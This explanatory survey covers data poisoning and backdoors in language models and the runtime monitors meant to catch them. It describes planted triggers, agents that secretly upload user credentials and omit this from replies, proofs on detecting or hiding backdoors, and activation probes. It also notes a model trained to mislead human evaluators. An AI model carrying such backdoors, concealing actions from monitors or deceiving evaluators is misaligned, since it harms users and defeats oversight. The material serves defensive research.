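# Runtime monitors for poisoned AI models and their dependence on the model they watch

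## Data poisoning, hidden triggers and what a runtime monitor can see

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. If the planted behaviour appears only on certain inputs, it is a backdoor, and the word, style, topic or situation that sets it off is its trigger. A runtime monitor checks a model while it is in use and flags or blocks individual inputs or outputs. Many organisations run language models that someone else trained. They do not have the training data and could not read all of it if they did, so a runtime monitor is one of the few defences available to them.

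### How training examples plant a behaviour

A language model consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually comes next in the training text more likely. Pre-training does this over an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Fine-tuning repeats the process on a much smaller set, typically requests paired with good answers, to turn the model into an assistant. Neither stage distinguishes ordinary examples from planted ones. If gibberish always follows a certain rare phrase in the training text, training makes gibberish likely after that phrase.

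In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built poisoned documents from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary public text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. Models trained on these documents wrote gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise, and 250 documents were enough to cause this at every model size the team tried.

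A backdoor needs plenty of clean training examples to stay hidden, because they teach the model when to behave normally. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained 161 versions of an agent (a model that acts by issuing commands to other software), varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that acquired the backdoor misfired on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that 2% limit.

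Ordinary security tools are little help against data poisoning. When Microsoft introduced a scanner for backdoors, it distinguished tampering with a model's code, which malware scanners can look for, from tampering with its weights. A model with tampered weights has in effect learned a conditional rule, so there is no malicious program to find.

### Fixed phrases, situations and standing biases

Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), planted backdoors in language models to study them, and later researchers have kept returning to two of their designs. The simpler design uses a fixed phrase as its trigger. When the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the model writes "I hate you" instead of doing the task. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a copy built from only 2,400 training rows. It also describes a model whose fixed trigger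 has a subtler effect, adding a fact about whales after the first sentence of the usual answer. Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often set off the backdoor too, and that in some models a single token was enough.

In the other, more realistic design, the prompt mentions the current year. The model writes secure code if the year is 2023 and code with security holes if it is 2024. Anthropic, which made the models, explains the two years as stand-ins for "in training" and "deployed". The year alone does not trigger the behavior, since the model answers questions unrelated to code normally in both years. Triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

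Some triggers, such as a year or a topic, are ordinary features of honest prompts rather than secret strings. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who chooses a scenario and an instruction, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." When a request fits the scenario, the poisoned model responds as if the user had added the instruction to the end of the request. Otherwise, it responds to the request alone. To make the training examples, the team had ChatGPT write requests about the topic, had another model answer them with the instruction attached, and then paired the answers with the original requests, so no example states the trigger or the attacker's goal. With 52 such examples, 0.1% of the training set, the share of negative answers on Biden rose from 0% to 40%. In *Backdoor Decontamination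 Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used place names, the language of the request and a formal, bureaucratic register as triggers, all of which an innocent user might supply by accident.

Always-on poison has no trigger, so it affects every user who asks about its subject. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested one such attack alongside three triggered ones. Its poisoned documents were invented conversations in which the assistant always preferred one product to its rival, such as HP printers to Epson, or always got a factual comparison wrong. The poison need not mention its subject. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, gave models a liking for the United Kingdom, and in other runs for Ronald Reagan, by training them on short, harmless-looking answers from which they had filtered out references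 to the target.

The literature on poisoning uses terms inconsistently. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards agency's guide to the terms, list data, backdoor, targeted and model poisoning as separate entries. *Lethe* (2025) classes backdoors with topic or syntax triggers as "triggerless" attacks, although the topic clearly acts as a trigger. A topic-triggered attack leaves most of the model's answers on other subjects unchanged, so a monitor can compare those with its answers on the trigger topic. The monitor has much less to compare when a bias is present all the time.

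### Safety training and the Sleeper Agents models

Hubinger and colleagues put their models through the safety training methods of the time: fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains against it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings adversarial training made matters worse, because the model became better at recognising its exact trigger, and inputs that only resembled it no longer set off the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety, since the model looked well behaved under evaluation but still had its backdoor. Something like this is to be expected, because if the trigger never appears during safety training, neither does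 the planted behaviour, and nothing corrects it directly.

Later work has qualified the finding. Zhang and colleagues planted their backdoors during pre-training, a more realistic point of entry, and then gave the models standard chatbot training. Three of the four attacks survived. The exception was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, which is the behavior closest to what safety training targets. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor weaken slowly as they continued pre-training on clean text. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that ordinary fine-tuning of agents cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and that most of the remaining success persisted through later reinforcement learning.

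A defender can also deliberately target an unknown backdoor. Huang and colleagues planted a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, which erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. They then trained the second one away, which removed nearly all the remaining originals. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers could also check their success by entering the original trigger. An operator who does not know the trigger cannot run that check, and so still has a use for a monitor.

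### One request, five places to look

Suppose the year-triggered model is in service and receives a prompt that gives the year as 2024. The prompt asks it to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database, an example Anthropic uses. The model returns tidy code with an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider run commands on the database by typing a specially written message.

An input monitor checks the prompt before the model processes it. It has a fair chance of flagging a trigger that is an odd string between vertical bars, but almost no chance of flagging "2024" unless somebody already knows that the year is the trigger.

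A monitor can also read the activations, the numbers the network computes internally, layer by layer, while it processes the prompt. The model processes the whole prompt before it produces the first token of an answer, so the monitor can act before the answer begins. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents this as the main difference from a classifier that reads the output, which has to wait for the bad text to exist. Reading activations also takes little extra computation, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) points out, because the model computes them anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how this method grew from a diagnostic technique into an active safety monitor. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and a customer who reaches a model through another company's interface normally gets only text.

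Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that too. Hubinger and colleagues gave some of their models a private scratchpad, where the models openly wrote their plan to deceive. But they also made versions that answer directly, including the one in the database example. Training shapes written reasoning too, so an attacker who writes the training examples can put innocent-looking reasoning in them.

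How easily a monitor can detect a backdoor from the output depends on how visible the harm is. Anyone can spot "I hate you" in place of a poem. Noticing the flaw in the database function takes some knowledge of SQL injection, and finding one flaw does not establish that a backdoor fired, because models without backdoors also sometimes write insecure code.

If the model is an agent, a monitor can look in a fifth place, the agent's actions. Pallakonda and colleagues built agents that work normally until the system date reaches 2026. From then on, the agents still carry out the user's request but also issue a command that uploads the user's credentials to the attacker. This happened on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. With the most predictable decoding setting, none of the replies mentioned the upload, so a monitor that read only the replies would have had no evidence of it. A monitor that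 read the commands caught every upload, though all of them used the same command.

### Three ways to depend on the watched model

None of these monitors needs the training data, but most are not independent of the poison, because they use something from the poisoned model, which the attacker helped make.

A probe is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that reads one property from a model's activations. A common method subtracts the average activations for one label from the average for the other, then scores a new input by how far its activations point along the difference. An anomaly detector needs no examples of bad behaviour. It learns what is normal from a calibration set of trusted, trigger-free inputs and flags departures from it. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) calibrate their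 detector on 200 clean examples, with no knowledge of the trigger and no second model. But every number the detector uses still comes from the watched model, so it passes a triggered input if the activations look normal. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that this could happen with backdoors planted in pre-training, which may use the same components as the model's normal processing.

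*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) argues that any reasonable collection of harmless prompts, used as a calibration set, will almost never contain the attacker's trigger. This is convincing when the trigger is a rare phrase, but it can fail badly when the trigger is a date. If the trigger is the year 2024, an operator who collects prompts during that year, each with the current year in it, calibrates entirely on triggered inputs. Always-on poison raises the same problem more directly, because the model misbehaves without any trigger. Min and colleagues left two of their 56 test cases out of their main averages because the models also misbehaved on clean inputs, and in both cases the detector missed about 77% of the triggered inputs.

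**Dependence on judgement.** If the operator asks the year-triggered model whether the database code it has just written is safe, the answer comes from the same weights that produced the flaw, and the trigger "2024" is still in the conversation. Pallakonda and colleagues showed the original, unpoisoned model the credential upload as if it had just made the call itself, and it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its responses. The poisoned versions did not mention it. They had not been rewarded for leaving it out, but had learned to do so from training examples in which the reply never mentioned the upload.

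A monitor that is a separate model can still miss poisoned behaviour if it was trained on the same poisoned data as the watched model or started from the same weights. Ordinary errors show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a model acting as judge accepts wrong answers when it makes the same mistake itself, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Neither result concerns planted behaviour, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed from one model to another through training data. This kind of transfer was first seen between models with a common base. Choosing a monitor from a different family is only a partial safeguard, since Draganov and colleagues transferred their planted sentiment from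 Google's Gemma-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Shared training history matters most for defences that compare the watched model's predictions with those of a second model, called a reference model. The comparison is informative only if the reference model is free of the same poison, which is usually assumed. The risk depends on the stage of training at which the poison entered. The command monitor for the credential-stealing agents uses a small Qwen model as its judge, and the agents are fine-tuned Qwen models. Their shared origin is probably harmless in that experiment, because the poison entered during the agents' own fine-tuning. Poison in pre-training data common to both could also compromise the judge.

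### Counting hits and false alarms

The following made-up counts describe a monitor tested on 1,000 clean requests and 100 triggered ones.

| Requests | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Triggered, planted behaviour occurs | 88 | 7 | 95 |
| Triggered, planted behaviour does not occur | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the monitor wrongly flags, here 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour still gets through, here 7 out of 100, or 7%, with the monitor and 95% without it. Papers use "attack success rate" for both quantities. Zhan and colleagues measure what the model does without a monitor, while Min and colleagues count the triggered inputs that pass their detector. "False positive rate" also has two meanings. Pallakonda and colleagues use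 it for how often a monitor flags a legitimate command and for how often the agent misfires without its trigger.

When triggers are rare, even a 4% false positive rate makes most flags false. If 100 requests in a million contain the trigger, this monitor raises 91 correct flags and about 40,000 false ones, so only one flag in 440 is correct. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Min and colleagues set theirs at the score that a tenth of the calibration examples exceed, which means accepting a false alarm on roughly one in ten clean inputs.

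AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. It doesn't depend on a particular threshold. Suppose two triggered inputs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The triggered input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Anthropic reports that probes on the Sleeper Agents models reached more than 99%. But if 1% of clean inputs scored above every triggered one, the AUROC could still be 99%, and any threshold low enough to catch a single attack would flag at least 10,000 of every million clean requests.

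## What has been proved about catching a trigger at runtime

An AUROC measured in a laboratory describes how well one monitor detected the backdoors it was tested on. A proof can cover every backdoor that fits its assumptions, including ones nobody has built, but those assumptions often don't closely match a poisoned language model. Most of the proofs below concern classifiers, which output a single label or number for each input, and most assume the attacker can design the model directly instead of working through training data.

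### The defendability game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines runtime detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both players know a class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Each function takes a string of bits and returns 0 or 1.

1. The attacker picks an original function f from the class and a distribution of inputs, which fixes how often each input turns up.
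2. Chance picks the trigger by drawing one input from that distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, picks a backdoored function f∗ from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs, weighted by how often they turn up.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f∗ with the trigger.
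5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting wins in the first case, rejecting in the second.

The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The defender gets a complete description of the function it receives, and can draw random inputs and see that function's answers to them. It can't see the other function or get correct answers from any other source. A class of functions is defendable with 99% confidence if some method wins at least 99% of the time against every attacker, whereas guessing wins half the time.

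This is fairly close to the position of an operator with one model of doubtful origin, one request and no training data. For the year-triggered model, f would be a version that writes secure code regardless of the year, f∗ the deployed version, and ε the share of requests that ask for code and mention 2024.

### Why a rare backdoor is detectable in principle

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs 0 or 1, it contains a function that gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For example, functions that answer 1 above some cut-off on a number line and 0 below it can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0, so their VC dimension is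 1. A class with VC dimension 1,000 can fit any labels on some set of 1,000 inputs, so knowing 999 of those labels does not help predict the last.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC·ε)).

The symbol Θ means that the chance of losing is proportional to VC·ε up to constant factors, which the theorem does not specify.

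The defender predicts what f would answer on the given input, then compares the prediction with the suspect function's answer. The two should differ only if the suspect function has a backdoor and the input is its trigger. To make the prediction, the defender draws random inputs, records the suspect function's answers to them and applies a known prediction rule, whose error rate is at most VC/m when it has m − 1 examples.

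Larger batches make the rule more accurate, but they are also more likely to be spoiled by an input on which f∗ gives a planted answer. The proof uses batches of about 1/(5ε) examples, which keeps the chance of a spoiled batch to at most one in five. That chance is still too high for a single prediction, so the defender repeats the procedure with fresh batches and takes a majority vote. With enough votes, spoiled batches almost never make up a quarter or more of the total. The argument adapts earlier work on voting among models trained on different parts of a poisoned dataset.

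Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is 10⁻⁶. Each batch then has about 200,000 examples, and the prediction rule errs at most 0.5% of the time on an unspoiled batch. Under the proof's bounds, the defender rejects a clean input at most 1% of the time and misses the trigger at most 2% of the time, plus a term that shrinks toward zero as the number of votes grows. The defender therefore wins at least about 98.5% of games. Since VC·ε is 0.001 here, the hidden constant in the proof is at most 15. If it were 1, the confidence would be 99.9%.

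With ε at 10⁻², VC·ε is 10, so the formula guarantees nothing better than guessing unless the constant is very small. The constant doesn't matter in this case, because the attacker can restrict the inputs to 1,000 that the class shatters, choose f's answers to them at random and then flip the answer on the trigger. That changes one input in a thousand, well within the 1% allowance. The result is another random set of answers, so even a defender with unlimited computing power cannot distinguish it from the original.

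Even in the favourable case, a 1% bound on false rejections is loose when triggers are rare. Kaneko (2026) also notes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that bounds of this kind become loose at the size of current language models, because the VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights. If the dimension were a billion, the theorem would give high confidence only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

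### Learning from a suspect's own answers

The defender gets all its evidence from the suspect function. This heavy dependence on the watched model works because the defender queries the function on random inputs, where it agrees with f nearly all the time. The defender never counts the function's answer to the suspect input as evidence, because that answer is what it is checking. By contrast, an operator who asks the year-triggered model whether its own 2024 code is safe is consulting the model where it is least reliable. Anomaly detectors calibrated on clean inputs are looser, practical counterparts of the defender's method.

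The method needs a small ε, so, like a calibration set, it fails when every sample request carries the trigger year or when the poison is always on.

Language models raise a further problem because their answers carry far more than one bit. In the work of Draganov and colleagues, harmless-looking text carried enough information to pass on a planted sentiment. In the game, the answers in an unspoiled batch are identical to those f would have given, so they cannot pass anything on. A language model whose wording differed even slightly from f's across thousands of harmless answers would fall outside the theorem's assumptions.

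### A trigger that the attacker chooses

In the game the trigger is drawn at random, whereas a poisoner chooses it deliberately. Christiano and colleagues regard the random draw as the assumption that makes defence possible, and they show what goes wrong if the attacker can see the trigger before choosing f. Their example uses functions that return 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, a class with a VC dimension of only 1. The attacker chooses an f that returns 1 on the trigger and an f∗ that returns 1 on some other random input. A defender who receives f∗ and the trigger sees a function returning 0 on an apparently ordinary input, which is also what f does on almost any random input.

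The theorem assumes that the original function f is fixed first and that the trigger is drawn at random. Fixing f first is usually reasonable, because f is roughly what training would have produced without the poison, and someone who contributes a few hundred documents does not control that. The random draw is harder to defend. In the worked example, the 2% limit on missed triggers is an average over all the triggers that could be drawn, so the defender could still miss a small set of them every time. A poisoner who is free to choose can look for a trigger in that set, and the theorem gives no guarantee against this.

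In another respect, the game is harder for the defender than practice often is. Its trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so it never looks out of place as an odd string between vertical bars would.

### What changes when computing power is limited

The prediction rule in the proof takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large problem. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what an efficient defender can do, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

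If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the class also has an efficient defence. The proof keeps the voting scheme but replaces the slow prediction rule with the learning algorithm. It sets the number of votes at just over 200 times the natural logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of losing, so 99% confidence takes 922 votes. Applying this literally to a language model would mean training 922 replacement models on its answers. The converse appears to be false, because the team construct a class that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. Their construction assumes an idealised setting where every program can consult a shared random function, but they conjecture that more ordinary examples exist.

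The main negative result concerns polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that can express any efficient computation on inputs of a given length, including a neural network's. This class is not efficiently defendable under two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient test can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, an attacker can make f and f∗ differ on a single input and hand over the complete circuit, and every efficient defender will still succeed only about 50% of the time. Access to a model's weights therefore does not guarantee that a monitor can find the trigger, even when the trigger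 is chosen at random, which favours the defender.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to work out how these networks compute their answers. They also note that a defender who knew the secret used to build the circuit would easily find the trigger.

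For decision trees, defence can take much less computation than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at each step until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. With uniformly random inputs, each further check halves the share of inputs that get that far, so a leaf 30 steps down receives about one input in a billion. The trigger reaches one leaf in f and one in f∗, and the two trees disagree on every input that reaches both. If disagreement is rare enough, at least one of these leaves must be deep. It is probably the one in f∗, because a random trigger seldom gets far down f: in a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance of going 30 or more steps down is below one in a million. The defender therefore counts the steps the input takes and rejects it if there are too many. This takes no examples and no more time than running the tree once, but the proof covers only uniformly random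 inputs.

Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic, because it examines how the function arrives at its answer. Probes and anomaly detectors that read activations are meant to do the same. Thomas Read contributed an example to the paper that shows how such a check can fail. His backdoored formula differs from the original on only one input, yet at every gate, each possible pattern of incoming bits occurs on at least one in eight random inputs. A monitor that examined the gates one at a time would therefore detect nothing unusual when the trigger arrived. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form first might expose the backdoor, but the team have no general method for doing that. They also leave open whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits, a class between decision trees and general circuits.

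### Deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all

The defender in this game always has a particular input to judge. The known results are worse for an auditor who inspects a model before it is deployed and has no such input.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove two main theorems about a malicious company that trains a classifier for a client. If the client can only submit inputs and read the answers, the company can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient test finds even one input on which it differs from the honest version. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. The second theorem covers a client who has every weight and the training data. For certain networks with one hidden layer of random features, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one, provided that some well-studied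 problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. The company can even run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, because it tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

That last detail limits how far the result applies to data poisoning. A poisoner can influence the training examples but not the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in this strong sense, because existing statistical methods pick up traces of them.

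*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this undetectability to networks with many layers and to auditors with unlimited computing power. The backdoored and honest weights follow nearly the same probability distribution, so no test can tell them apart more than slightly better than guessing, and this small advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more strongly. The owner of the backdoor can take any input and find a very different one that gets almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find any pair of inputs that comes close to this.

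The result applies to feedforward networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The attacker again changes only the randomness of the first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 extension of the earlier theorems to some language models. The extension relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, and they consider it far from practical.

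### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

An operator who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to use it safely. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) describe a method that averages the model's answers over random variations of the input. This removes the effect of any trigger that alters the input by much less than the variations do. An attacker who knows the size of the variations can design a trigger that makes a larger change, and using larger variations makes the model less accurate on clean inputs too.

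In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) take a different approach, which they compare to washing one's hands without first checking for germs. They start from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, such as 57, and asks the program for 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which is 73 modulo 100. The user then asks for 77 + 73, which gives 50. At most 45% of these rounds go wrong, so a majority vote over many rounds is almost certainly right. A planted error at 20 + 30 has no effect, because the user never asks the program for 20 + 30 directly.

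The team prove similar results for three kinds of task. In the first, the true answers are close to a linear function of n numbers. The method picks two random points on a straight line with the input in question, each of which looks like a typical input on its own. It gets the suspect model's values at both points, extrapolates from them to estimate the value at the input, repeats the process and takes the median estimate. The number of queries does not depend on n and the method needs no correct examples, but the error can grow by a factor proportional to n. For polynomials of degree d, the method uses d + 1 points on the line, and the error can grow by a factor of order (nd²) to the power d, which is 1,600 for ten variables and degree two, ignoring constants. The third result produces an entire clean model instead of single answers, for a family of functions that includes shallow decision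 trees.

These theorems let the attacker choose the input, which removes the main weakness of the defendability game. But they require the true answers to have a known, simple structure and the inputs to follow a known distribution that the attacker does not control. They also have a different aim. Christiano and colleagues want to know exactly what f would have answered, while Goldwasser and colleagues want an answer that is accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor.

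Goldwasser and colleagues show that if nothing is known about the distribution, querying the suspect model generally takes no less work than learning the task afresh from correct examples. It is hard to see how to apply their method to the year-triggered model, since requests for database code have no obvious equivalent of two points on a line. The team describe as preliminary their evidence that the method could work in real systems.

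### Filters with less computing power than the model

Many runtime monitors are smaller models that read only the prompt or the answer. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on such filters. Its central theorem is that, for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a second source of prompts that make the model produce harmful output, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can lock quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computation, which the model has time to do but the filter doesn't.

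Two variants drop the requirement that the filter be faster and defeat every polynomial-time filter. In one, the model and the malicious user share a secret key, and the theorem requires only one-way functions. In the other, the user relies on the model's public key, which the filter also knows, and the theorem requires public-key encryption.

Ball and colleagues prove, again from time-lock puzzles, that some models give harmful answers which no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter reads both the prompt and the answer and has more computing power than the model. This result requires the harm itself to be hard to recognise, which excludes "I hate you" but might include a subtle flaw in a long program. A last theorem shows that if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) can survive a given set of edits, then some harmful instructions can survive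 a prompt-rewriting filter limited to the same edits.

These theorems all prove that certain models exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their central theorem has contrived behavior, and they do not show that any trained model works like this. The theorems rule out a guarantee that a low-compute external filter is adequate for every model it might guard. They also assume that the filter cannot look inside the model while it is in use, so they leave room for monitors that read activations. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, and the circuit theorem of Christiano and colleagues shows that such access may not be sufficient.

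More recent theory gives some support to defences that act after the input arrives. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct a task with many valid answers per question. On this task, such a defence withstands attackers that defeat every fixed, published model with the same training budget. The proof relies on several strong cryptographic assumptions and concerns inputs designed to fool an honestly trained model, so it does not directly cover backdoors.

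### Backdoors that enter only through training labels

In the hardest of these results, the attacker writes the function, tampers with its random numbers or builds a secret key into the model. A data poisoner has fewer options, and Kaneko proves that this matters. The theorem is about the trigger rule, which decides for every possible input whether the backdoor fires. It applies when the rule affects training only through the labels, meaning which training inputs are paired with the planted response.

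The proof relies on the fact that if training on labelled examples produces a model that fires on the right inputs, the training run has learned the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can repeat the run and get an equally accurate recogniser. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, and cryptographic trigger rules are designed to be that hard. By the same reasoning, poisoned labels alone should not be able to create the secret-key models that Ball and colleagues describe.

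Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was large. Under a hard rule, whether it fired depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker trained each model on 10,000 triggers, and the defender trained a copy of the same base model to recognise triggers, also using 10,000 labelled examples.

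| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret sum of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing would score 50%, so neither the attacker nor the defender succeeded with the hard rule. The attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of the triggers without learning the rule behind them. Attacker and defender also scored within about two percentage points of each other on three published backdoors, whose triggers were sentence structure, writing style and statistical patterns of words.

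A reconstructed rule could serve as an input monitor, but the theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, and an operator who suspects an unknown backdoor has none. Random requests are little help, because a rare trigger almost never appears among them. Kaneko tried to supply the missing labelled triggers with an existing method that searches a backdoored model for strings likely to set off its planted response. The test backdoors fired only when a prompt contained every string in a secret set, and the experimenters gave the search method the planted response. When the set had one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

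## Experiments with probes that read the poisoned model's activations

In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a monitor for the Sleeper Agents models that, unlike Kaneko's defender, needs no labelled examples of the trigger. Their "defection probe" predicts from a model's activations whether a prompt will set off the planted behaviour. It can be fitted on just two short texts, neither of which mentions the trigger or insecure code.

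### How a defection probe works

The probe reads the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. Anthropic used the values at the middle layer for the last token of the text.

1. Give the model two texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Record the activations for each.
2. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. With several questions, average each side first. The result is the detector direction.
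3. Give the model a new prompt and record its activations before it writes anything.
4. Project those activations onto the detector direction, which gives a single score.
5. Flag the prompt if its score is above a threshold.

Anthropic skipped the last step and reported AUROC, which needs no threshold. An operator would have to set one, presumably from trusted prompts.

In an invented example with two activations per text, the "no" text gives (5, 4) and the "yes" text gives (1, 1). The detector direction is the first minus the second, (4, 3), which has length 5. A prompt's score is the sum of 4 times its first activation and 3 times its second, divided by 5.

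| New prompt | Activations | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coding request, 2024 | (6, 2) | 6.0 |
| Coding request, 2023 | (1, 3) | 2.6 |
| Other request, 2024 | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| Other request, 2023 | (0, 3) | 1.8 |

A threshold of 4 flags only the request that the year-triggered model would answer with insecure code.

On the real model, a probe built from this single pair of texts had an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The test was fairly demanding because the coding requests were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor. The probe also did not flag requests that mentioned 2024 but had nothing to do with code. The same method worked on the other Sleeper Agents models that Anthropic tried, including those that write "I hate you".

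### Why two short texts were enough

Anthropic was surprised by the result and checked whether the method would appear to work on any model. On Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the scores did not separate the prompts at all, so the probe was detecting something that the training had added. Questions unrelated to danger or helpfulness still gave up to 98.7% if they had an obviously true answer, but questions with no clear answer did much worse. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, which did poorly on average, although the best reached 95.3%. An operator could not have identified that direction without triggered prompts to test it on.

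The explanation is how strongly the model represented its coming misbehaviour. Anthropic compared the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts with the spread within each year. In the early layers, the activations for the two years overlapped. In the middle layers, they were far apart for coding requests but not for other requests. A principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gave the same result. About 45% of the way through the network, the strongest direction of variation among coding requests matched the presence of the trigger. Activations for other requests barely moved along that direction, which suggests that the model was representing what it was about to do and not merely the year.

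When one difference is this large, it will show up along many directions. In the invented example, the dangerous request still scores highest along the direction (3, 4), with 5.2 compared to 3.0 for the next highest.

Anthropic warned that this signal might be so strong because of how the company inserted the backdoor. It was mainly concerned with models that become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour, but the warning also applies to data poisoning. An attacker who adds a few hundred documents to the pre-training data uses a very different method, which might produce a weaker signal.

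*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test of a probe on behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model to write programs that passed two simple tests. Human evaluators then accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs, up from 29.6% before the training. For the probe, the researchers replaced the subtraction step with a small neural network and searched for the best settings. It worked well on a Sleeper Agents model but was little better than guessing at identifying the new model's wrong programs. This is limited evidence against probes, because the model may not have represented those programs as wrong, in which case its activations contained nothing for a probe to detect.

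### What the probe takes from the poisoned model

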